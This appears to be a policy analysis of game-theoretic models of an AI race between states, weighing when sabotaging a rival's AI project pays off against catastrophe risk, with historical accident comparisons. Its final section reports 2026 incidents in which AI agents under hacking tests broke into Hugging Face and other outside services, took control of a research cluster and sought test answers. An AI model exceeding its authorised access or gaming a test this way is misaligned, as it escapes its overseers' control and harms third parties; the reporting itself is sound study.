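Tan's remedies work by changing the parts of the payoffs that do not cancel. One is to make developers deposit a large sum, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose this money, so the deposit discourages going first. The threat of sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues could have a similar effect. If B expected to lose 30 in damaged equipment by racing, it would race only if the prize exceeded 50, rather than 12.5. This calculation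 extends Tan's formulas to a case he does not discuss, and it assumes that B cannot avoid the damage by deploying before A attacks.

Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize. A quarter share raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 25, and a share of about 48 per cent raises it to 262.5, the level at which deployment is worth the risk to both states together when C is 500. The guarantee would also reduce the follower's fear of domination, which is one of its motives for sabotage. Tan is less confident about inspections alone. They could calm the early part of a race by showing that nobody is close to finishing. Near the end, though, a state that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. It might also attack.

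### The saviour premium

The calculation changes if a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Letting the rival go first would then increase the danger, and the catastrophe no longer cancels. The advantage of leading becomes:

π(own)V − I + C × (π(own) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose A puts its own chance of safe success at 0.8 and B's at 0.7. If C is 500, the premium is 500 × 0.1, or 50. That is more than the investment of 10, so A would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If C is 1,000, the premium doubles to 100.

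So a larger catastrophe can speed up the race if each state believes it is the more careful one. If A and B both put their own chance at 0.8 and the other's at 0.7, both have a premium of 50, although they cannot both be right. Tan sees similar reasoning among the heads of AI companies, several of whom have justified competing at the frontier by saying they would handle the technology more responsibly than others. He also doubts that a serious but survivable accident would slow the race, because it might convince governments that C is larger than they thought, which would increase the premium.

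Under the same formula, shared danger does restrain a state that thinks its rival is safer, though Tan does not dwell on this case. If A put B's chance of safe success at 0.9 and its own at 0.8, the premium would be −50 with C at 500, and A would hold off on sabotage until the prize exceeded 75. With C at 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 137.5.

Sabotage could raise the attacker's premium, although this is an inference from Tan's model and not a result in his paper. Suppose A attacks and B rebuilds in haste, so that B's chance of safe success falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If A's own chance stays at 0.8 and C is 500, A's premium rises from 50 to 100. A's attack has then given it a stronger reason to deploy before B does. This applies only if B might still finish, because otherwise A would have no dangerous rival to beat.

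A might also make its own system less safe by hurrying. In Tan's model, the chance of safe success rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If two years of research gave A a chance of 0.8, one year would give it only about 0.55, which is worse than B's 0.6 after the attack. A could instead use B's lost year for a third year of research, which would raise its chance to about 0.91. The delay improves safety if A spends it this way, but the larger premium tempts A to deploy early.

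### When both states can choose to hold back

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, reaches a more hopeful result with a similar shared cost. In its model, each of two states chooses between careful development and a faster approach that puts less effort into reducing risk. If either state accelerates, both incur a cost, K, when AGI arrives.

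To put numbers on this, suppose the state that builds AGI first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If they develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A careful state facing a faster rival comes first only one time in four. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 60 | 40 − K |
| State accelerates | 80 − K | 60 − K |

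If the rival accelerates, the state loses K whatever it does, and it gains 20 by accelerating too. This is Tan's cancellation effect. If the rival is careful, the state can avoid losing K by being careful as well. When K is less than 20, the state still does better by accelerating, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When K is more than 20, the game becomes a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's.

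Restraint is possible here because neither state has chosen yet, and the catastrophe does not happen if both choose to be careful. Tan acknowledges this difference, saying that the RAND model describes the situation before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way. Both models imply the same choice for a state whose rival is certain to race.

Even a very large K therefore does not guarantee restraint. Abraham and colleagues think each side needs some way to check what the other is doing. If A sabotaged B and expected B to respond by accelerating, the right-hand column of the table would apply, and K would no longer give A a reason to be careful.

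They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each round also brings returns from ordinary AI progress, which are smaller than those from AGI but can help to keep the states cooperating. Suppose K is 10 in the example above, so that a state gains 10 by breaking away if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, careful development needs to bring only about 1.1 more per round than breaking away to keep the state cooperating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to bring 10 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as governments come to believe that AGI is close.

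None of these models lets one state damage the other's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, does include sabotage. In its simplest game, the United States' and China's economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. The last version includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate instead of sabotaging each other.

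### When one state can reduce the danger alone

Tan assumes that a state cannot make the world any safer by being careful while its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states might accept a moratorium on superintelligence, assumes that it can. In its model, each state either races or pauses to put safety first. A pausing state is slower but can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. A victory by a racing state carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

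They measure the harm from losing control against the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. In a contest between two equally capable states, where the winner takes the whole prize and technological uncertainty is at the low level used in one of their examples, their formulas imply that a state whose rival pauses should also pause if the catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9.

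Between those two values, the states can end up either both pausing or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, which lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. When the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than a better chance at the prize.

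Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the two states are level, and a state that is behind usually sabotages its rival to close the gap. Suppose state B is far enough ahead of state A to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both followed the same policy, and that the loss from a catastrophe would be 1.5 times the gain from a safe victory. In the model, B pauses and A races, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. If A could wipe out B's lead by sabotage, both would race, and the risk would rise to 15 per cent. A's own expected payoff would fall from about 0.24 to 0.20, even before subtracting any losses from the attack itself.

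That result is calculated from their formulas. They don't discuss this case, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of only 1, B races even with its lead, and A gains by catching up. Still, the result shows how an attack could harm the attacker by frightening a cautious leader into racing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when rivals would slow down voluntarily. They wrote in September 2026, after several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Their model has two firms, although they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the most advanced system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster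 could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, the disaster rate is the same however far the leading firm has gone beyond safety. Suppose the safe speed, set by the pace of safety research, is half the maximum. Suppose also that at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, while its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1. If both race instead of keeping to the safe speed, their profits grow faster by 0.5. If the disaster rate is below 0.5 (roughly a 39 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time), they cannot both keep to the safe speed permanently, because either does better by racing. If it is above 0.5, both would rather keep to the safe speed, and each will do so if it expects the other to as well.

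Racing can still be stable up to a disaster rate of 1, if each firm expects the other never to slow down. Above 1, a leading firm slows down even if it expects its rival to keep racing. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader can remove it by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. The leader is willing to do this partly because Fudenberg and Koh's model has no single decisive prize. Each firm earns profits along the way, and a firm that loses its lead still has a business. If losing the lead meant losing everything, as Tan assumes, slowing down would be much less attractive.

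Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that speeds up unnoticed can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the lead grows the longer it stays hidden. Over part of the range in which restraint would otherwise be possible, a long enough delay in detection makes it unworkable. An attack that drove B's project into secret sites could have this effect. The attack could also slow safety research. If safety research advanced at a quarter of the maximum speed instead of half, the disaster rate needed to sustain restraint would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. At a rate of 0.6, where restraint had been possible, the firms would then race.

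### Why sabotage does not fit the cancellation effect

The cancellation effect depends on a catastrophe being equally likely whichever option a state chooses. This is a reasonable simplification for two equally careful states that are both about to deploy. It does not hold for sabotage, because an attack is meant to delay B's system or make B less likely to finish it. An attack can also make a catastrophe more likely if B does finish, because B may rebuild with less testing.

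If an attack changes the overall chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, A's expected loss changes by 50 when C is 500 and by 100 when C is 1,000. A larger catastrophe therefore gives A a stronger reason to carry out an attack that lowers the chance and a stronger reason to avoid one that raises it.

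## The attacker's choice worked through in numbers

Whether A should attack depends on how far sabotage would set B back, what it would do to B's safety work, and how A ranks a catastrophe against domination. A small model shows how these factors trade off. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts about real states.

Five quantities describe A's position:

- a is the probability that B finishes first.
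- r is B's accident risk on completion, the probability that its system causes a catastrophe if B finishes it.
- C is what such a catastrophe would cost A.
- M is what A would lose if B's system worked and B used it to dominate A.
- K is what the attack itself would cost A, including any retaliation.

An attack changes the first two quantities to a' and r'. A's expected losses are then:

Without an attack: a[rC + (1 − r)M]

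With an attack: a'[r'C + (1 − r')M] + K

The attack pays if the second figure is smaller. In this first version, A loses nothing when B does not finish first.

M is probably smaller than C. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model that treats the two as equally bad, but describes this as unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If M equalled C, B's accident risk would not affect A's decision, because A would lose the same amount whether B's system worked or failed.

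### The base case

Suppose B has a 0.6 chance of finishing first, and an attack by A would cut this to 0.4. B's accident risk is 0.1. A would lose 100 in a catastrophe, 40 if B dominated it, and 2 by attacking.

Without an attack, A expects to lose 0.6 × (10 + 36), or 27.6. With an attack, it expects to lose 18 + 24r'. The two are equal when r' is 0.40, so attacking lowers A's expected loss as long as B's accident risk rises to less than four times its original level. If M is only 10, the limit on r' falls to 0.15.

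| | A's expected loss if M is 40 | A's expected loss if M is 10 | Chance that B causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27.6 | 11.4 | 6% |
| Attack, r' = 0.10 | 20.4 | 9.6 | 4% |
| Attack, r' = 0.15 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 6% |
| Attack, r' = 0.20 | 22.8 | 13.2 | 8% |
| Attack, r' = 0.40 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 16% |
| Attack, r' = 0.60 | 32.4 | 27.6 | 24% |

For other numbers, as long as C is greater than M, the limit on r' is:

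([a(rC + (1 − r)M) − K]/a' − M)/(C − M)

A government that fears domination will therefore accept a much higher accident risk from its rival than one that fears only accidents. If M were zero, the limit would be 0.10, and A could not accept any rise in B's accident risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) calls this difference "enmity". In its model of a race between two states, a disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state, and losing the race does between 0 and 1 to the loser, depending on how hostile the states are. The base case corresponds to an enmity of 0.4, and the case with M at 10 to an enmity of 0.1. In the paper's example, if America developed a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might. Greater enmity in the model either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

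K, A's expected loss from the attack itself, may be the hardest number to keep small. If sabotage carried a 5 per cent chance of starting a war as bad for A as a catastrophe, K would rise by 5 and the limit on r' would fall from 0.40 to about 0.19. A 10 per cent chance of war would raise K to 12, and the attack would then leave A worse off even if B's new system were perfectly safe.

B's chance of finishing first and its accident risk may also change together. If B rebuilt carefully, a' might be 0.3 and r' might stay at 0.1, and A's expected loss would fall to 15.8. If B skipped its tests, it would be more likely both to finish first and to have an accident. With a' at 0.5 and r' at 0.4, A's expected loss would be 34, well above the 27.6 it expected without an attack.

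How far behind B is after the attack may affect how it rebuilds. In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state learns more about the technology over time and can deploy either a powerful version it understands poorly or a weaker one it understands better. A state that is very far behind usually gives up. A hostile state that is behind but could still win may gamble on the powerful version, though it would choose a safer one if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders might reduce the danger by helping such a state catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead, but they warn against treating this as a general rule.

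Sabotage that leaves B slightly behind A might make B more reckless than sabotage that leaves it far behind. If B's chance of finishing first after the attack (a') is 0.5 and its accident risk (r') is 0.3, A expects to lose 31. If a' is 0.2 and r' is still 0.3, A expects to lose only 13.6. Once an attack cuts a' to about 0.25, A does better by attacking, however high B's accident risk becomes.

### What shared exposure changes

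Now suppose that only 5 per cent of the harm from an accident in B would reach A. C falls from 100 to 5, and everything else in the base case stays the same. A's expected loss is 21.9 without an attack and 18 − 14r' with one, so attacking lowers A's expected loss at any value of r'.

A's expected loss also falls as B's system becomes more dangerous, because A would lose 5 if the system failed and 40 if it worked. If r' were 1, A would expect to lose only 4.

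This gives A a reason to make B's system dangerous. Suppose A's agents corrupted B's safety tests without delaying the project, and B's accident risk rose from 0.1 to 0.5. With 5 per cent exposure, A's expected loss would fall from 21.9 to 15.5, even including the cost of the operation. With full exposure, it would rise from 27.6 to 44. Shared exposure therefore discourages sabotage that works by causing an accident.

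With the other numbers unchanged, the attack is worthwhile for A at any r' if the exposure share is below about 58 per cent. Above that, the limit on r' falls as more of the harm reaches A.

| Share of the harm that reaches A | The attack pays while r' is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | any value |
| 50% | any value |
| 60% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Shared exposure does not always change A's decision. If A expects r' to be 0.2, it attacks whether it is hardly exposed or fully exposed. If it expects r' to be 0.5, it attacks when hardly exposed and even at 60 per cent exposure, but holds back when fully exposed.

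A worse catastrophe also lowers the limit on r'. With full exposure and C at 1,000, the limit is about 0.17. However large C becomes, the limit never falls below 0.15, the value at which the attack leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged at 6 per cent.

### When the attack does not stop the rival, and when the rival is already reckless

In the extreme version of the doubts in MIRI's essay, B finishes first just as often after an attack, so a' stays at 0.6. A's expected loss with an attack is then 26 + 36r', and attacking reduces A's expected loss only if r' is below about 0.04, less than half of B's accident risk before the attack. If that risk stayed at 0.1, the attack would increase A's expected loss by 2.

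The calculation leaves out the value of delay itself. A government might value another year without superintelligence even if the year changed nothing about how the project ended. If B has a 0.6 chance of finishing first, A would have to value that delay at more than about 3.3 to make up for the 2 it loses by attacking. People who consider any superintelligence fatal could reasonably value a year that highly, but it would be odd for a government mainly concerned with its position relative to B to do so.

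Suppose instead that B was reckless from the start, with an accident risk of 0.7, and that an attack would again cut B's chance of finishing first from 0.6 to 0.4. A expects to lose 49.2 if it holds back. If it attacks, it expects to lose 42 even if B's next system is certain to cause an accident. The attack is therefore worthwhile however careless B becomes. With the other base numbers, this is true whenever B's original accident risk is 0.5 or more.

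This depends on the attack reducing B's chance of finishing. If B's accident risk was 0.7 before the attack and B still finished first just as often after it, r' would have to fall below about 0.64. A gains more by stopping B when B is reckless, but B's recklessness does not help A if A cannot stop B.

### A smaller loss for the attacker and a larger risk for everyone

An attack can benefit A and still make a catastrophe more likely. The chance that B causes one is ar before an attack and a'r' afterwards. In the base case, the chance before an attack is 6 per cent. An attack raises it if r' is above 0.15, but A still benefits from attacking as long as r' is below 0.40.

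If r' = 0.3, the chance of a catastrophe doubles to 12 per cent, while the chance that B finishes a working system and dominates A falls from 54 per cent to 28 per cent. A's expected loss falls from 27.6 to 25.2. A country that would suffer from the accident but did not care whether A or B became dominant would face twice the danger and gain nothing in return.

By contrast, attacking the reckless B slightly reduces the danger even in the worst case, where B's next system is certain to fail. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.7) to 40 per cent.

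*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI laboratories that share the harm from a catastrophe, with each counting only its own part. In this model, the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent when the laboratories race, but would be about 4 per cent if they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for more of the difference than does the harm that each laboratory ignores. Similarly, A's fear of domination in the sabotage model makes a higher chance of catastrophe acceptable to A.

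### The attacker's own project

So far, we have assumed that A is safe whenever B does not finish first. But A is probably building a similar system, which could also fail. Suppose A finishes first whenever B does not, and A's system also has an accident risk of 0.1, with full harm to A if it fails.

In the base case, this adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4 to A's expected loss without an attack. An attack makes A more likely to finish, so the added loss rises to 6. The limit on r' falls from 0.40 to about 0.32.

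If B's accident risk is also 0.1 both before and after the attack, the total chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent whether or not A attacks. C then has no influence on the decision, which is the cancellation effect that Tan describes. A attacks only because it would rather finish first than be dominated. If r' is above 0.1, the attack makes a catastrophe more likely overall, and C affects the decision again.

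A could use the time it gained to make its own system safer. If this halved A's accident risk to 0.05, the limit on r' would rise to about 0.44, which is higher than if A had no project. But A might instead hurry, perhaps because it expected B to retaliate. If hurrying doubled A's accident risk to 0.2, the limit would fall to about 0.07, and the attack would benefit A only if it left B's system safer than before.

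| A's accident risk after the attack | The attack pays while r' is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 |

Retaliation could also undo the attack's main benefit. Suppose B responded by damaging A's project, so that B's chance of finishing first returned to 0.6, and both countries' accident risks doubled to 0.2 as they rushed to rebuild. A's expected loss would be 41.2, compared with 31.6 if it had left B alone.

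Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. The higher limit for an attacker with no project of its own seems to support him, but only if nobody else finishes when the United States is delayed. Suppose China finishes whenever the United States does not, that China would dominate Russia just as thoroughly, and that its system has an accident risk of 0.1. Attacking the United States would then benefit Russia only if the American accident risk were below about 0.02, because the attack would mostly change which country dominated Russia.

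### How much safety the extra time can buy

None of this shows whether A could halve its accident risk in the time gained. The closest published calculation, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a follower during a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from one to the other. The follower starts six months behind.

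Gan assumes that researchers learn about safety over time and that this knowledge makes every later system less dangerous. The leader can pause its capability research for 12 months before the follower, which is six months behind, overtakes it. The follower needs more than six months because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

The chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on how the leader uses those 12 months. If both countries race, it is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses but devotes its computing power to serving customers, it is still 71 per cent. If the leader moves the computing power from capability research into safety research, it falls to 29 per cent.

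Slowing the follower would let the leader pause for longer. Gan considers a case in which the follower's own research runs 25 per cent slower, as restrictions on its hardware might cause. Sabotage could have the same effect. The leader's longest pause grows from 12 months to 13.5. If the leader uses all of it for safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 29 to 24 per cent. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the chance falls only to 28 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from using the extra six weeks for safety. Gan leaves out the cost of slowing the follower (K) and assumes that the follower's own safety work continues at the same rate, so the figures also omit any effect of an attack on r'.

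They also assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes, for example because the winner can protect everyone against the other's system. If the follower keeps going and its system can still fail, the leader's 12-month pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent. The follower's safety then matters much more than the leader's head start. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader does at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe with the pause would be 62 per cent. If it kept its own programme but also adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance would be 47 per cent. In that case, sharing safety research with B could do more for A than delaying B.

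Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. The rule reduces the chance that the leader's own system, considered alone, causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But when the follower is racing, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The slowdown comes late, when the systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up, so two very capable and poorly understood systems exist at once. A country that is behind could cause much the same result by sabotaging the leader late, although destroying chips would also leave the leader with less computing power when it resumed.

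Gan's figures also show how an attack might help A even if B remained just as likely to finish first. In one scenario, a country stops capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff period, gains no new computing power, and carries on with ordinary safety research. Its accident risk falls from 75 to 40 per cent. Sabotage would have roughly the same effect if it delayed B by a year while B's safety researchers continued undisturbed. With a and a' both at 0.6 and the other costs from the base case, A's expected loss would fall from 51 to 40.4.

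However, the fall to 40 per cent is an assumption. Gan took it from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, whose judgement was about a system of outside safety checks, not a pause. If B's safety researchers learned nothing during the lost year, its accident risk would stay at 75 per cent, and A's expected loss would rise to 53.

### Uncertainty about the rival's risk

A would have to guess r, and expert estimates vary widely. In the surveys behind the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often about 5 per cent, while the estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome in one earlier survey was 31 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These surveys cover AI in general, not a particular country's project, which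 might be much better or worse run than average.

With the other base numbers unchanged, the limit on r' is 0.25 + 1.5r, which is about 0.33 if r is 0.05, 0.48 if r is 0.15 and 0.72 if r is 0.31. A government that takes the lower survey estimates seriously should therefore worry more about provoking a careless rebuild than one that takes the higher ones seriously.

If A is unsure of r, it can use its average estimate, because its expected loss rises in proportion to r. This assumes that B's accident risk is unrelated to its chance of finishing first. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that r is 0.05 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.75. The average is 0.19, most of which comes from the less likely value. The same rule applies to r'. If A thinks r' is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the attack breaks even. It would lower A's expected loss by 4.8 if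 r' is 0.2 and raise it by 4.8 if r' is 0.6.

Learning more about B's project before deciding whether to attack can be worth more to A than the attack itself. Suppose M is 10, r is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, and B's accident risk after an attack would be 0.3 in either case. Without knowing r, A expects to lose 16.8 whether it attacks or not. If A could learn r first, it would attack only if r were 0.35, and its expected loss would fall to about 12.8. Knowing r would therefore be worth about 4 to A, twice the cost of the attack.

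If B were careful, it would benefit from providing this information, since A would then leave it alone. But showing that its system was safe might not protect B from a government that feared domination. With M at 40, A would gain from attacking even a B with no accident risk if A expected r' to be below 0.25.

### Attacking more than once

If B rebuilds after the first attack, A must decide whether to attack again. Suppose each attack reduces B's chance of finishing first by a third, doubles B's accident risk and lowers A's payoff by another 2.

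| Number of attacks | B's chance of finishing first | B's accident risk | A's expected loss | Chance that B causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 27.6 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 22.8 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 21.1 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 21.6 | 14% |

The first attack leaves A better off by 4.8, the second by less than 2, and the third leaves it slightly worse off. Each attack raises the chance of a catastrophe.

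Later attacks would probably also add more to A's loss, because B would improve its defences. If the second attack had to be a missile strike that added 10 instead of 2, A's expected loss would be about 29, higher than if it had never attacked. Even ending B's project for good would be worth only 27.6 to A in the base case, which would justify 13 attacks that add 2 each but only two that add 10 each.

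A might try to prevent a hurried rebuild by promising to leave B alone if B rebuilt carefully, but the promise would be hard to believe. Suppose B rebuilt carefully after the first attack, with a 0.4 chance of finishing first and an accident risk of 0.1. From then on, A would expect to lose 18.4 if it kept its promise and about 15.9 if it attacked again, even though the second attack would double B's accident risk. B could work this out in advance and might rush to finish before A attacked again.

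## How far the harm from a failed AI project travels

In the worked example, A's exposure to an accident in B was an assumption. Many arguments about sabotage assume that this exposure is almost complete, so that a failed AI project would hurt A as much as B, but most nuclear accidents don't spread harm that evenly. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the evidence has to come from accidents with other technologies, the smaller AI failures of 2026, and arguments about what more capable systems could do.

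### Reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose for the 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem above normal, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Someone at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, which is roughly the yearly dose from natural sources there. The sealed building around the reactor held in nearly all the radioactive material. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but it increased public distrust of nuclear power and led to much stricter regulation.

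A far larger release followed the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Explosions, venting and leaks sent radioactive material into the air. UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure*, an assessment by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, describes heavy releases in the first week and a rate thousands of times lower by the start of April. Japan ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, later evacuated some places further away, and restricted the sale of contaminated food.

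Geography also helped, since about 80 per cent of the release went out over the Pacific and settled there, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Ten years later the committee's chair, Gillian Hirth, said in a statement from the UN Information Service (2021) that no documented harm to residents' health could be directly attributed to the radiation. The committee does not assess distress or the loss of homes and livelihoods, which fell mostly on Japan.

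Chernobyl is the exception. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Soviet plant. The reactor had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, and a fire carried radioactive material high into the air for about ten days, after which the release dropped sharply. Alarms went off at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Rain brought the fallout down in patches across Europe, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. Workers later enclosed the ruined reactor in steel and concrete.

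Even so, most of the harm stayed in the Soviet Union. Radiation sickness killed plant workers and firefighters, and thousands of people in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia later developed thyroid cancer, many of them after drinking contaminated milk as children. The Chernobyl Forum, a joint review by UN agencies and the governments of those three countries, found in 2005 that over 70 per cent of the area with significant caesium fallout was in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. The rest was spread across many countries, so no foreign state suffered nearly as much as the Soviet Union.

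### A virus and a computer worm

In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier began infecting people in northern China and the Soviet Union. Travellers carried it around the world within about a year, and public health measures did not stop it. The harm was smaller mainly because most people over about 25 had some immunity from similar viruses that had circulated until 1957. The strain's descendants kept circulating until a new pandemic strain displaced them in 2009.

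The virus was almost identical to samples from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer since then. How it got out is still disputed. World Health Organization virologists thought a laboratory accident unlikely, after laboratories in both countries said they had not worked with such strains recently. The American virologist Peter Palese later wrote, citing a Chinese colleague, that the outbreak came from vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, also considered a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory accident. Whether the cause was an accident or a trial, people in the country responsible were among the first to fall ill.

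NotPetya, a destructive computer program, was an attack rather than an accident, but it spread far beyond Ukraine, its apparent target. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. In June 2017 the program entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software, spread through their internal networks and made the data on their computers unreadable. It then reached other countries through multinational firms with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it also struck Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

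NotPetya spread mainly inside networks it had already entered, so firms with no link to Ukraine mostly escaped. Other firms limited the damage by disconnecting their computers. Russia's losses appear to have been much smaller than Ukraine's, so the case is weak evidence that such an attack hurts the attacker as much as the target.

Radioactive fallout thins out as it travels, but a virus or computer worm copies itself, so it can do as much damage in the thousandth place it reaches as in the first. How much a country suffers then depends less on distance than on whether the virus or worm can get in and whether the country's people or computers are already protected. A virus or worm can also spread widely without doing much harm in most of the places it reaches. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, reached computers in many other countries but did little there because its designers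 had aimed it at one kind of equipment.

The Federation uses worms and pandemics as analogies for a rapid loss of control over AI. It puts the economic cost of Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion, and warns that an AI system acting against people could do far more damage than either because, unlike a virus, it could plan. However, the most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, which would limit their spread. Most of the computers that a worm could infect would be useless for running a copy.

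### Which AI failures would reach the attacker

AI failures vary in reach at least as much as these older accidents did. The exposure shares below are rough judgements because nobody has been able to measure them.

| Kind of failure in B | How the harm could reach A | A's exposure share | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system fails inside its own project | Through services that A buys from the project | Close to none | Whether the system has access to anything outside |
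| AI agents act on outside networks | Through A's computers, accounts and online services | Low to moderate | A's connections and defences, and whether B can switch the agents off |
| A military system malfunctions | Through a mistaken strike or an accidental war | High, and possibly greater than B's | Whether people have time to check before they act |
| A superintelligence escapes everyone's control | Through networks, machines and people in every country | Close to complete | Whether any country could hold out against it |

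Most AI accidents so far belong in the first row. Jackson finds that the harm from them has been fairly modest and has fallen largely on the people or organisations that caused them. For example, if an AI agent deletes its owner's code, the owner may lose months of work, but a rival state is unaffected.

### The incidents of 2026

The harm from a failure at OpenAI in July 2026 spread beyond the company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. On 4 July the models' activity took down an internal software service. A week later the models broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world.

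According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained access details for the company's messaging system. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and its products kept working. In an earlier notice about the breach, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read content, and said it had found no other activity of comparable severity.

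Hugging Face detected the agents, stopped them on its own systems, and disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity, and connected them to the breach the next day. One of its teams had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem in early July had not understood how serious this was. A state exposed to a rival's AI might therefore get no warning from the rival, because the rival might not know anything had gone wrong.

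The damage was also limited because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The breach is better evidence of which systems AI agents can get into than of how much damage they would do if they had a destructive goal.

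In another incident that year, OpenAI agents entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, so the developer and the affected service were in different countries. Tests of Anthropic and Google models also led to breaches of outside companies. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations and that harmful software from one of them had run on 15 systems. None of the year's incidents was a catastrophe, and people contained all of them.

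These cases show that the harm can spread from the project to other countries, but they do not suggest that it would fall equally on every country. A's exposure would depend on how many of its services the agents could reach, how quickly its security teams noticed them, and where the agents were running. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the tests, but if copies had been running on computers abroad, it would have needed help from the owners of those computers or from foreign governments.

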